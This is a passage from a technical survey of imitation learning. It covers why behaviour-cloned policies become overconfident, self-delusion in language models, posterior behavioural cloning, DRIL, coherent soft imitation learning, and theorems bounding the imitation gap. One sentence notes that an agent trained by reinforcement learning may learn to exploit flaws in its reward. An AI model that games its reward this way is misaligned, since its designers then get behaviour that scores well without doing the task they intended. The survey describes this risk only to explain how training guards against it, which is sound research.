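Watson and colleagues illustrate how a bell-curve policy, whose behaviour away from the data is undefined in principle, typically collapses there to the limits of the action range. The network's output tends to keep rising or falling beyond the recorded states, and many policies then pass it through tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. If the raw output varies by 0.5 on either side of a centre at 0, the steering commands run from −0.46 to 0.46. If the centre has drifted to 3, they run from 0.987 to 0.998. This range is about 80 times narrower, although the network's own width is the same.

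A policy that chooses from a list of actions can behave similarly. Suppose the logit gap between two actions is 1 at the edge of the recorded region, giving the preferred action a probability of 0.73, and grows by 2 per metre beyond it. Three metres out, the gap is 7 and the probability is 0.999, although the recordings contain no data from those three metres. Another network, or the same one with different starting weights, might extrapolate to equal probabilities or to near-certainty about the opposite action.

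### Knowledge the expert had

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Leo Gao, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a cause of overconfidence unrelated to sample size. A human demonstrator may have more common-sense knowledge than the model that imitates them. The human seldom needs to ask questions, so the clone learns to ask just as seldom. It then goes ahead without asking, even when it lacks a fact the human relied on.

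Let h be the missing fact. The clone's action distribution averages over its possible values:

π(a | s) = Σ P(a | s, h) P(h | s).

Sampling an action from this average is equivalent to guessing a value of h and then acting as the expert would after observing that value. Gao's main worry is that nothing signals this failure. The designers can try to give the model everything the expert had, but if they forget something, the model acts on a guess about the missing fact.

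Conversely, a model with more knowledge than the demonstrator will make checks it doesn't need. A mismatch can also arise when both have the same information. If using a calculator slightly reduces reward, and the model is worse at mental arithmetic than the human it imitates, it will use the calculator too rarely.

Gao means calibration relative to the learner's own knowledge. A clone can lack this calibration even if it matches the expert's action frequencies exactly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The recordings omit this knowledge and show the expert opening each box half the time and always getting the prize. The clone also opens each box half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated by the definition used to compare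 BC with GAIL.

The error appears when the model predicts what follows its choice. In the recordings, the expert always opened the box containing the prize, so the model assigns a probability of 1 to finding the prize in whichever box it has just opened. The true probability is one half, because the model chose at random and its choice carries no information about the prize. The model nevertheless treats that choice as evidence, as if the expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

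Over many steps, this can lock a policy into a mistake. Their second example has five slot machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 first and gets nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. If the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the probability rises to 33% instead, because the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best arm, while a missing reward is only three times as likely if it isn't. Each further unrewarded pull of arm 3 that the model treats this way doubles the odds for arm 3 against any other arm.

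Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds in which arm 1 was the best. In one run, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times. In another it settled on arm 2, and it found arm 1 in only one run. When the model did not treat its own pulls as evidence and learned only from the rewards, it ended up pulling arm 1 almost exclusively in all three runs. Three runs are very few, but the arithmetic shows that the first result was not just bad luck.

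The model in these simulations had the exact probabilities, so more demonstrations would not have helped. Ortega and colleagues point out that this bias persists however much data there is and however flexible the model. Even recordings of every possible sequence would not remove it, because the outcomes in them still depend on what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues propose consulting the expert during training, as DAgger does. Without access to the expert, the designers need assumptions about what was hidden.

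The problem disappears if nothing relevant is hidden from the policy, and it is small if the observations nearly reveal the missing fact. A policy without memory is partly protected because it does not receive its own past actions as input, but those actions can still influence it by changing the state it observes. Suppose human drivers move left when they see a parked lorry that the car's sensors miss. In the recordings, a car left of centre usually stays there for a while. A clone that drifts left by accident may then hold that position as if there were a lorry.

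The replies to Gao's post raised no objections. One pointed to Ortega and colleagues' paper and another to an earlier essay, *Against Mimicry*.

### Does this happen in language models?

Gao considers invented facts in the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 to be examples of this failure. Ortega and colleagues give a more specific account, in which the hidden variable is whatever the human writers knew and each generated word is an action. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next words. Human writers have usually checked the names they state, so the model treats the guess as established and builds on it. But a false statement could also come from small counts or an unfamiliar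 prompt, so invented facts alone do not confirm this mechanism.

Douglas and colleagues tested the mechanism in a small artificial game. A padlock has 15 switches, and the player flips one per turn until the switches match a secret code. Ten positions of the code are the same in every game and five are random. Douglas and colleagues trained a small three-layer transformer, the type of network used for language models, on games played by experts who knew the whole code and never needed a second try. The transformer could learn the ten fixed positions but had to guess the other five.

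The delusion, measured as the KL divergence between the model's predictions of whether the lock would open and the true probabilities, was 1.39 after training on the experts' games. Further training on the model's own games, with failed attempts labelled as failures, reduced it to 0.18. The model's accuracy at finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The further training therefore taught the model that its guesses often fail, but could not teach it the missing digits.

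The labels were essential because, as Ortega and colleagues warn, a model that trains on its own text as if it were any other text only confirms its errors. In the padlock game, the model's actions came with their real consequences. Douglas and colleagues name full-scale language models as the next step, so their result shows that the mechanism exists and can be corrected, but not how much it contributes to errors in current chatbots.

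Gao expects reinforcement learning to improve calibration for a similar reason, since an agent that is too sure or too hesitant earns less reward. But the agent may also learn to exploit flaws in the reward. Designers often discourage this by penalizing the agent for moving away from the cloned policy, but the usual penalty, a KL divergence, penalizes improvements in calibration as much as any other change. Gao suggests looking for a penalty that is smaller for these improvements, but doesn't propose one.

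### Which causes also affect GAIL

Small counts affect GAIL too. A weak discriminator or an entropy bonus may leave some probability on an action that never appears in the recordings, but neither adjusts that probability to the number of recordings.

Unlike BC, GAIL never trains its policy to maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions, so training doesn't directly push the policy to place a very narrow bell curve on each one. But the discriminator is a classifier trained by maximum likelihood, and with a few hundred expert pairs a large network can push D towards 0 and 1, just as BC does with the policy's probabilities.

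Training in the environment helps a GAIL policy return from unfamiliar states to familiar ones, but only if it visited those unfamiliar states during training. In other states, it extrapolates as a cloned policy does, and if it uses the same network and tanh function, its actions can collapse to the action limits in the same way.

GAIL doesn't give the learner the expert's missing knowledge either. Suppose the learner could look into the boxes before choosing. An expert who knows where the prize is never looks, so a clone would never learn to look, and GAIL's discriminator would give looking a low reward. But GAIL trains the policy on reward summed over the whole trajectory. If the discriminator also receives the contents of the opened box, the reward for finding the prize every time might outweigh the low reward for looking. This isn't guaranteed, and the policy would have to try looking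 during training to learn it.

### Posterior behavioural cloning

Overconfidence is a problem when a cloned policy will be trained further. Developers of robots and language models often train a policy with BC and then improve it by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. If the clone never tries an action, those attempts provide no evidence that the action is good.

Wagenmaker and colleagues propose *posterior behavioural cloning* to deal with this. In a problem small enough for a table, BC's action frequency is T(s, a) / T(s), where T counts occurrences in the recordings. The posterior policy instead uses

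(T(s, a) + 1) / (T(s) + A),

where A is the number of available actions. This is the average over all possible experts under a uniform prior, which gave 0.75 in the example with two visits. With three actions, two identical observations give 0.6 to the recorded action and 0.2 to each of the others. After 1,000 identical observations, the others get about 0.001 each.

They judge a policy by its *action coverage*. A policy π has coverage γ if

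π(a | s) ≥ γ · π_E(a | s)

for every state and action, where π_E is the expert's policy. Sampling one of the expert's actions then takes at most 1/γ times as many attempts as it would take the expert. In the two-visit example with two choices of A, the counting policy has a coverage of 0 because it never picks B. The posterior policy gives B a probability of 0.25 where the expert gives it 0.3, for a coverage of 0.83.

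Their proof that BC can exclude the necessary actions uses a task with one step and three actions. The expert picks the first action with probability 1 − 4ε and each of the others with probability 2ε. Only the second action is rewarded in one version of the task, and only the third in the other. For ε = 0.01, five demonstrations contain neither of these actions 82% of the time. The clone then always picks the first action and gets no reward. Its experience is identical in both versions however long it practises, so no learning method can use that practice to work out which action is rewarded. Any policy the method settles on gets at most half the best possible reward in at least one version.

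This is an extreme case because the expert performs badly, earning only 0.02 on average. The result also relies on probabilities of exactly zero, which a softmax network never outputs. A network has a similar problem when its coverage is so small that the useful action does not come up in any practical number of attempts.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that making the clone act at random some of the time is a poor remedy for overconfidence if the policy must also perform as well as BC before any further training. In their example, half the episodes begin in a state where one wrong action ruins the episode. The other half begin in states where the expert picks each of two actions half the time, and some of these states appear only once in the recordings.

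Suppose an episode has 50 steps, and the policy picks one of the two actions at random 10% of the time. It then makes a mistake on 5% of steps in the demanding episodes and completes only about 8% of those episodes. Reducing the random share to 0.1% raises the completion rate to about 98%. But in a rare state, the policy now gives the unrecorded action a probability of only 0.0005, while the expert gives it 0.5.

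The posterior policy widens the clone's action distribution in states with few observations. The clone may well be wrong there already, so the widening does little harm on average. Wagenmaker and colleagues mix the BC policy with a share α of the posterior policy, where α is one divided by the largest of the number of actions, the episode length and a logarithmic term. With 1,000 demonstrations of the 50-step task, α is 0.02. Leaving aside a small extra smoothing term that their theorem requires, the unrecorded action in a rare state gets a probability of about 0.007, roughly 13 times its probability under the 0.1% random policy. In the demanding state, with about 500 observations at each step, the chance of a mistake is about 0.00004 per step.

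In general, the mixture keeps BC's performance guarantee and reaches a coverage of roughly 1 / (A + H), where H is the episode length. This holds up to logarithmic terms and for actions that the expert does not choose very often. No method with the same guarantee can achieve coverage better than about 1/A.

For robots with continuous actions, counting is impossible, and the algorithm estimates the uncertainty in three stages:

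1. Draw many new datasets at random from the demonstrations, with replacement, and train a separate network on each to predict the expert's action.
2. In each recorded state, measure how much the networks' predictions vary.
3. Train the final policy by ordinary BC, but add random noise to each recorded action in proportion to that variation.

The noise is exactly justified if the expert's actions follow a bell curve with known variance σ² and the unknown mean has a standard normal prior. After T observations, the mean has a variance of σ² / (σ² + T), which adds to the expert's own variance. With σ² = 1, the total is 1.5 after one observation and 1.01 after a hundred. For real demonstrations, the networks' disagreement only approximates the variance of the mean. The method addresses small counts and the shrinking bell curve, but Stage 3 adds noise only in recorded states, so it does not directly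 control what the policy does on the hard shoulder.

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested diffusion models, which can represent action distributions of almost any shape, on the simulated robot tasks of Robomimic and Libero and on a real robot arm. The table shows success rates before and after one method of improving the policy. The robot practised each task and learned from these attempts to estimate the value of an action. It then sampled several actions at each step and took the one with the highest estimate. It made 2,000 practice attempts in simulation and 100 on the real arm.

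| Task | BC before | BC after | Posterior BC before | Posterior BC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic, Lift | 71.0% | 68.1% | 69.7% | 81.3% |
| Robomimic, Can | 43.1% | 76.9% | 44.7% | 84.5% |
| Robomimic, Square | 17.9% | 54.4% | 18.1% | 56.8% |
| Libero, average of 16 tasks | 22.2% | 36.3% | 23.5% | 63.4% |
| Real arm, put corn in pot | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Real arm, pick up banana | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

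The simulated policies performed about equally well at first, but posterior BC improved more with practice. Both real-arm tasks began from the same ten human demonstrations of putting corn in a pot. Each result came from only 20 attempts, so the differences before practice could easily be due to chance. On several Robomimic tasks, posterior BC reached a 75% success rate with about half as much practice when using two other reinforcement learning methods.

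Uniform noise did better in these experiments than the theory might suggest. Adding the same amount of noise to every recorded action raised the final Libero average from 36.3% to 47.6%, a gain about two fifths as large as posterior BC's. The starting success rate was slightly lower, at 20.9%. On Can with only 1,000 practice attempts, uniform noise beat posterior BC by 77.9% to 75.0%.

Another experiment on Lift tested why the broader policy helps by using one policy to collect the practice attempts and another to propose actions afterwards. When BC collected the attempts and posterior BC proposed the actions, the success rate was 82.7%, about the same as when posterior BC did both. With the roles reversed, it was only 29.4%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having better actions to choose from at the end, not from more varied practice.

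These success rates support the claim that BC leaves out useful actions, but they don't measure how far BC's probabilities are from the expert's. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

### Disagreement as a cost

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (DRIL; Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) uses the disagreement between cloned policies to steer a new policy away from states in which its confidence would be unfounded. DRIL trains several policies on random resamples of the demonstrations and measures the variance of the probabilities they give to an action. It then trains the new policy in the environment, using reinforcement learning to reduce the variance the policy encounters and BC to keep its actions close to the expert's.

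Brantley and colleagues illustrate the cost with a table of three states and two actions, in which the expert never visits the third state. Under a uniform prior, the probability of either action there could be anything from 0 to 1, with a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. After ten identical observations, the variance is 0.006. Minimising the cost therefore favours policies that leave the third state, although no demonstration includes it. In practice, they simplify the cost to −1 if the variance is within the normal range for the demonstrations and +1 if it is above that range.

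In 500 simulated trials of this task with as few as one demonstration, BC did well on average but failed badly in some trials, while DRIL did well in all of them. DRIL also beat BC in most of six Atari video games with between 1 and 20 expert trajectories. BC itself did much better in six simulated control tasks, and in several it matched the expert with only three trajectories. DRIL clearly outperformed it there only for a two-legged walker with five trajectories or fewer.

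Unlike GAIL's reward, DRIL's cost stays fixed during training, which makes it easier to optimise. But the method relies on the policies disagreeing outside the data. They do so by construction in the three-state table, but if neural networks all extrapolate to the same action limit, they agree and the cost is low even though the state is unfamiliar. For the same reason, Brantley and colleagues' bound on the lost return becomes useless as the smallest disagreement outside the data approaches zero.

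The cost also cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones in familiar states. If an expert takes a wrong turn 10% of the time and the recordings contain many examples, the policies all assign the wrong turn a similar probability, so the cost of both turns is low. Brantley and colleagues therefore keep the BC loss, which favours the usual turn.

### Policies that return to a prior

Watson and colleagues' method, coherent soft imitation learning, is designed to make a cloned policy follow the expert near the demonstrations and return to a broad prior distribution elsewhere. It replaces the network's last layer with a wide layer of periodic functions. These functions are bounded, so the output cannot keep growing outside the data as an ordinary network's does. The weights on these functions are uncertain, and training reduces that uncertainty mainly for states that resemble recorded ones.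 Training also penalises weights for moving away from the prior without support from the data.

The cloned policy q then supplies its own reward for reinforcement learning:

r(s, a) = α [log q(a | s) − log p(a | s)],

where p is the prior and α sets the scale. With three actions and a uniform prior, if the clone gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 and α is 1, that action earns 0.99. An action with a probability of 0.05 earns −1.9. In an unfamiliar state the clone should match the prior, so every action earns 0, and the policy gains more by returning to states where it can earn a positive reward.

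If an overconfident clone gave an action on the hard shoulder a probability of 0.999, that action would get a reward of 1.10, more than the expert's action gets on the road. Reinforcement learning would then steer the policy toward the clone's mistakes. Because the wave-like layer returns to the prior only approximately, Watson and colleagues recommend correcting the reward during training with data from the policy's own attempts.

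"Coherent Soft Imitation Learning" tests robustness in a small tabular environment with one goal and one forbidden state. All the policies were learned without wind, and BC matched the expert's score of 1.237 in those conditions. With random wind, which lowered the expert's score to 0.052, BC scored 0.002 and coherent soft imitation learning scored 0.044, about the same as GAIL. In simulated walking and running, the new method came close to the best of the other methods. With a complex simulated robot hand, it matched or outperformed BC, while adversarial methods performed poorly.

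A single demonstration was enough in some of these control tasks, although the initial clone was ineffective on its own. The method needed up to 200 human demonstrations for tasks that involved picking up and assembling objects. When BC failed despite plenty of demonstrations, as in an assembly task that used camera images, further training with the clone's reward also failed.

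## Theorems on how much return is lost with few trajectories

An overconfident clone can still perform well, because its return depends only on the actions it takes and the states they lead to. Theorists have therefore bounded the imitation gap directly, in terms of the number of states S, the number of expert trajectories N, and the *horizon* H, which is the number of steps in an episode. Unless stated otherwise, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed H.

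The bounds hold up to a constant factor. A gap of order SH²/N quadruples when H doubles and halves when N doubles, but the constant in front might be 0.1 or 10. An *upper bound* limits the gap in every task that meets the assumptions. A *lower bound* means that every method has at least one task where it loses that much, although it may lose far less in others.

### The quadratic bound for behavioural cloning

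Ross and Bagnell proved the classical bound for BC in 2010. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, outline the argument for a deterministic expert. Suppose the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step and earns nothing after its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The gap is therefore

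Σₜ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (H − t + 1) ≤ min(H, εH²).

One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps lost afterwards. With ε = 0.0001, the sum is about 48 points for an episode of 1,000 steps and 187 for one of 2,000, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

The argument assumes that mistakes are irreversible. If the clone could always get back on course within ten steps, it would lose about ten points per mistake, and the gap would grow only in proportion to H.

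Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which a policy that errs with probability ε loses about εH². Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in this example BC copies the expert perfectly after one trajectory. The example therefore does not show how much BC loses with a given number of demonstrations.

### The limit for recordings alone

Rajaraman and colleagues settled how much return is lost with few trajectories in tasks with finitely many states, where the expert may follow a different policy at each time step. Seeing the expert's action in a state at step 3 then gives no information about the right action in that state at step 4.

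If the expert is deterministic, BC makes mistakes at any given step only in states that are missing from the recordings at that step. Suppose the expert is in a certain state with probability p. All N trajectories miss that state with probability (1 − p)^N, so the state adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the clone's error rate. This bound is small for common states, which are almost always recorded, and for extremely rare ones, which the expert seldom visits. It peaks at about 0.37/N, when p is close to 1/N. Summing over all S states gives an error rate of at most order S/N, and so a gap of at most order SH²/N.

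No method that learns from recordings alone can do better in general. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, describes the task used to prove this lower bound. The expert's action always leads to a random good state, and any other action leads to a bad state with no reward and no way out. One good state is common, and each of the others is drawn with probability 1/(N + 1).

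With 20 states, two actions and 100 trajectories, the learner meets an unrecorded state on 6.6% of its steps in the good region. It can only guess there, so it makes a fatal mistake on 3.3% of steps and lasts about 29 steps on average. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it loses about 970 points.

Since the gap cannot exceed H, the limit is of order min(H, SH²/N). The second term is smaller only if N exceeds SH, which is 20,000 trajectories in this example. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for BC trained on a handful of trajectories.

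The same lower bound holds for methods such as DAgger that can ask the expert what to do in the states they reach, provided they act in the environment for only N episodes. They still reach states they have never seen, and in N episodes they also learn little about which states their actions lead to. GAIL cannot query the expert, but it usually runs for far more than N episodes.

For an expert that acts randomly, the upper bound for BC grows only by a factor of log N and does not depend on the number of actions. Small counts make such a clone overconfident, but the expected gap doesn't measure this overconfidence because it averages over datasets. Suppose the expert picks action A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 in a state that appears once in the recordings. The clone then always picks the recorded action. That action is A in 70% of possible datasets and B in 30%, so the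 clone's behaviour averaged over datasets matches the expert's.

### How knowledge of the environment helps

A learner that can try actions in the environment can see where they lead, which can help it in a state missing from the demonstrations. If one action leads to states the expert often visits and another leads to states the expert never visits, the learner has a reason to prefer the first.

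Rajaraman and colleagues study the ideal case, in which the learner knows the environment's transition probabilities exactly. Their method, MIMIC-MD, copies the expert in recorded states. Elsewhere, it picks actions that bring its state visits close to the expert's. For a deterministic expert, its gap is at most of order

min(H√(S/N), SH^(3/2)/N).

For 1,000 steps, the second term is about 32 times smaller than BC's SH²/N. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) proves that even when the environment is known, no learner can in general avoid a gap of order H^(3/2)/N if there are three or more states.

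In practice, an adversarial method has to learn about the environment by interacting with it. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that when demonstrations are scarce, this takes at least on the order of σ² log²|P| / ε² rounds of interaction, where ε is now the tolerated gap, |P| is the number of candidate environment models, and σ² is a variance. Halving ε therefore quadruples the bound. The bound also contains a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

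### Tasks with no way back

The bounds so far do not explain why adversarial methods can match an expert in simulated walking tasks with a single trajectory. Xu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the structure of these tasks. When a simulated robot takes a wrong action, it may fall, which ends the episode. They define a class of finite tasks with this feature:

- In each good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to another good state. Every good state has some chance of coming next.
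- Any other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state.
- Bad states earn nothing and lead only to bad states.

Their method, TV-AIL, is an adversarial method like GAIL but uses a simpler distance. At each step, it adds up the absolute differences between the learner's and the recorded expert's state-action frequencies, and it chooses the policy with the smallest total over all steps. (TV stands for *total variation*, the usual name for this distance.) If the learner knows the transition probabilities and finds an exact minimum, its gap is at most of order

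min(1, √(S/N)).

This does not depend on H. However long the episode and however few the trajectories, the learner loses about one point at most.

A two-step example illustrates this. There are two good states, s₁ and s₂, and a bad state b. Each episode starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and the expert's action leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. One recording goes from s₁ to s₁ and the other from s₁ to s₂, so neither includes the expert's action in s₂ at the first step.

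In s₂, BC chooses each of the two actions with equal probability. Half of all episodes start in s₂, so BC chooses the wrong action there in a quarter of episodes and loses both points each time, which gives a gap of 0.5.

Suppose TV-AIL gives the expert's action in that state a probability of β and copies the expert everywhere else. In the first step, the learner is in s₁ half the time and in s₂ half the time, but the recordings are all in s₁. The differences add up to 1 whatever β is, because the recordings contain neither action in s₂. In the second step, the frequencies do depend on β:

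| State at the second step | Learner | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.25(1 + β) | 0.5 |
| s₂ | 0.25(1 + β) | 0.5 |
| b | 0.5(1 − β) | 0 |

These differences add up to 1 − β, so the total over both steps is 2 − β. This total is smallest only at β = 1, where the learner always takes the expert's action and the gap is zero. The recordings contain no example of that action in that state at the first step, but the wrong action would take the learner to b, where the expert never goes.

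Xu and colleagues' proof for longer episodes works backwards from the second-to-last step in the same way. All the remaining gap comes from the final step, because it has no later step to guide it.

In this example, the adversarial method is rightly more confident than BC in an unrecorded state, because it puts all its probability on the right action, whereas BC spreads its probability equally. GAIL makes the same choice if its Jensen-Shannon divergence is computed separately at each step and there is no entropy bonus. State-action pairs missing from the recordings all add the same amount to the divergence per unit of probability, so only the second step can decide between the actions. A neural network trained with BC might not split its probability equally in s₂, but nothing in its loss would favour the right action.

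Xu and colleagues also tested a task with 19 equally likely good states, one bad state and two actions. With 1,000-step episodes and one trajectory, BC's gap was 998.87 and TV-AIL's was 0.71. With ten trajectories, the gaps were 997.60 and 0.55. With one trajectory, doubling the episode length to 2,000 steps raised BC's gap to 1,998.88 but left TV-AIL's at 0.71.

BC's result is easy to check. One trajectory records only one of the 19 good states at each step, so the clone has an 18/19 chance of being in a state that was not recorded. There it has to guess, and it guesses wrong half the time. It therefore lasts 1.1 steps on average and loses 998.9 of the 1,000 points.

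The single trajectory also gives a very poor estimate of how often the expert visits each state. The absolute differences between the estimated and true frequencies summed to 1,895 out of a possible 2,000. Older analyses bound the gap of adversarial methods by this estimation error, but that bound is useless here because it exceeds H. TV-AIL does well because it only needs to detect that the expert avoids the bad state, and one trajectory is enough for that.

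The assumptions are strong. A walking robot, for example, can make many small errors without falling, and it cannot move from any good posture to any other in one step. Xu and colleagues say their analysis extends to tasks with several safe actions if the reward depends only on the state.

### Tasks where later steps reveal nothing

Xu and colleagues then prove that TV-AIL can lose a large share of the return in an opposite class of tasks, where only the expert's action earns a reward. The state never changes during an episode, whatever the learner does, so later steps provide no guidance. In the worst case, the gap in return is of order min(H, H√(S/N)).

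TV-AIL can make mistakes in these tasks even in states that the recordings cover. Suppose two states are equally likely, and four of ten recordings are from the first state and six from the second. The learner is in the first state half the time, but the expert is there in only 40% of the recordings. If the learner always takes the expert's action there, its frequency for that state-action pair is 0.1 higher than in the recordings. If it takes the action only 80% of the time, that frequency matches, but it takes an action the expert never takes with frequency 0.1. The total difference is the same in both cases, so TV-AIL can choose either.

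TV-AIL may therefore settle on an 80% probability for the expert's action, although all four recordings from that state show the same action. It then loses 0.1 points per step on average, or 100 points over 1,000 steps. BC loses nothing because both states appear in its training data. The adversarial policy has higher entropy than BC in this state, and it is worse calibrated because the expert is deterministic.

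The tie comes from using absolute differences. The Jensen-Shannon divergence in this example is 0.010 if the learner always takes the expert's action and 0.074 if it does so 80% of the time, so an exact GAIL solution would copy the expert. Xu and colleagues report that GAIL and two older adversarial methods may also have gaps that grow with the horizon in such tasks. For GAIL, such a gap would have to come from unrecorded states or imperfect training.

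BC's gap also grows with H in these tasks, but it shrinks faster as the number of trajectories increases. BC loses return only if the episode begins in an unrecorded state, which has probability at most order S/N. Its gap is therefore at most order HS/N, compared with H√(S/N) for TV-AIL. With 20 states and 2,000 trajectories, S/N is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1.

Xu and colleagues expect tasks with such isolated states to be rare in practice, but real tasks may still contain some of this difficulty. For example, if the expert sounds the horn before a blind bend and no other car is coming, the horn doesn't affect where the car goes next.

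### Cloning with one policy for all steps

The quadratic limit for BC assumes a separate policy for every time step, but most neural-network policies use the same weights throughout an episode. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that BC with shared weights can avoid the extra factor of H, even without access to the environment.

They make two main assumptions. First, the expert's policy is one of the policies the learner can represent, a condition known as *realisability*. Second, the return of any episode lies between 0 and R. They write Π for the set of available policies and |Π| for their number. If the expert is deterministic and BC minimises the usual log loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

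8R log(2|Π|/δ) / N.

H does not appear in this bound. If the only reward is one point for finishing the task, R is 1 and longer episodes need not increase the gap. If each step can earn a point, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with H.

The proof uses the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. Until the first disagreement, both take the same actions and visit the same states. The probability of a disagreement is therefore the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, so errors measured on the expert's trajectories also apply to the clone's. An episode without a disagreement loses no return, and one with a disagreement loses at most R.

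The log loss suits this argument because minimising it maximises the likelihood of whole trajectories. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit the chance of a disagreement in an episode to order log|Π|/N. The classical argument starts from an average error rate per step, ε, which only limits that chance to εH.

The value of log|Π| explains the apparent conflict with Rajaraman and colleagues. With 20 states and two actions, there are 2²⁰ deterministic policies that use the same table at every step, so log|Π| is about 14. If the policy can use a different table at each of 1,000 steps, log|Π| is about 14,000, and with R = H the bound is again of order SH²/N, apart from a factor that depends on the number of actions.

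This distinction also matters for Xu and colleagues' experiment, in which the expert takes the same action in all good states at all times. One trajectory of 1,000 steps passes through each good state about 53 times, so a clone that used one table for the whole episode would almost certainly see every good state and make no mistakes. BC had a gap of 999 because it treated the episode as 1,000 separate problems with one observation each. The experiment is therefore good evidence for how TV-AIL uses later steps, but it doesn't explain why a network with shared weights would fail.

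Foster and colleagues tested their prediction with a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, scaling the rewards so that the expert's return did not depend on episode length. BC's gap to the expert barely changed as episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps, and in BeamRider it fell slightly. They suggest that longer episodes help because each one contains more state-action pairs.

In a third task, a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order, and its gap did grow with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex. A bound with no explicit H can therefore still depend on the horizon through log|Π|.

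They also prove that every method has a gap of at least order H/N on some task where each step can earn a point. This holds even if there are only two candidate policies and the learner knows the environment and can query the expert, so it covers adversarial methods too. Xu and colleagues' bound without H is consistent with this because it applies only to tasks in which wrong actions can be detected.

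### Experts that act randomly

For a random expert, Foster and colleagues' bound on the gap is of order

√(σ² log|Π| / N) + R log(N) log|Π| / N,

with the dependence on δ left out. Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected return. It is zero if all the actions the expert might take are equally good. An expert who passes an obstacle on the left or right equally often, with the same return either way, has high entropy but adds nothing to σ². If the choices do affect the return, σ² can be as large as R², and the gap may shrink only with the square root of N. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can generally avoid this slower rate.

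Rajaraman and colleagues' bound for random experts shrinks faster, in proportion to log(N)/N, because it averages over all possible datasets. A clone that commits to one of the expert's actions does better or worse than the expert depending on which action it commits to, and these differences cancel in the average. Foster and colleagues' bound holds for most individual datasets, where the differences do not cancel. Overconfidence from small counts can therefore reduce the return from a particular set of recordings, even when the expected gap between expert and clone is zero.

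### The bounds side by side

The table gives the approximate size of each upper bound for a deterministic expert, 20 states, two actions and episodes of 1,000 steps, with each step worth up to one point. The figures leave out constant factors, so only large differences between them are meaningful. I cap them at 1,000, the largest possible gap.

| Learner and task | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
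|---|---|---|---|
| BC with a separate policy for each step (Rajaraman and colleagues) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| MIMIC-MD, known environment (Rajaraman and colleagues) | 1,000 | 141 | 6 |
| TV-AIL, no way back from a mistake (Xu and colleagues) | 1 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| TV-AIL, states that never change (Xu and colleagues) | 1,000 | 141 | 14 |
| BC with one policy for all steps (Foster and colleagues) | 1,000 | 14 | 0.14 |

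With ten trajectories, only TV-AIL has a useful guarantee, and only in tasks where the agent cannot recover from a mistake. The other methods may perform well, but these theorems do not prove it. Foster and colleagues' result strongly supports BC with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. With its constant of 8 and δ = 0.05, their bound falls below 1,000 only after about 140 trajectories.

The advantage of adversarial methods with few demonstrations therefore depends on the task. In theory, they do best where mistakes lead to states the expert never visits. If two actions lead to the same states, more trials in the environment cannot show which one the expert prefers.

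### Demonstrations that contain mistakes

Foster and colleagues assume that the learner's goal is to match the recorded expert. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a learner that must match a better policy than the one it observes. At each step, the recorded expert follows the ideal policy with probability 1 − η and a noise distribution with probability η, like a driver whose hand occasionally slips.

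For a deterministic ideal policy, the number of trajectories that BC needs is of order

(1 − η)^(−H−2) log|Π| / ε,

even if the learner knows the noise rate and the noise distribution. Here ε limits the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and ideal policies' trajectories, a measure that in turn bounds the gap. A factor this large is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that learns only from the noisy recordings.

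The exponential factor arises because long recordings are rarely free of slips. With η = 0.01 and H = 1,000, only about one recording in 23,000 contains no slips. If a slip takes the expert somewhere it can't return from, the rest of the recording contains no information about the ideal behaviour further along the route.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that a learner can avoid this exponential growth by acting in the environment and asking the noisy expert for an action in each state it reaches. A slip in the expert's answer then affects only one label, because the learner's own action determines the next state. If the noise is known, the number of rounds grows no faster than H². If the ideal policy is deterministic, the number of rounds need not grow with H, even when the noise is unknown, provided the noise rate is low enough and no single wrong action is too common.

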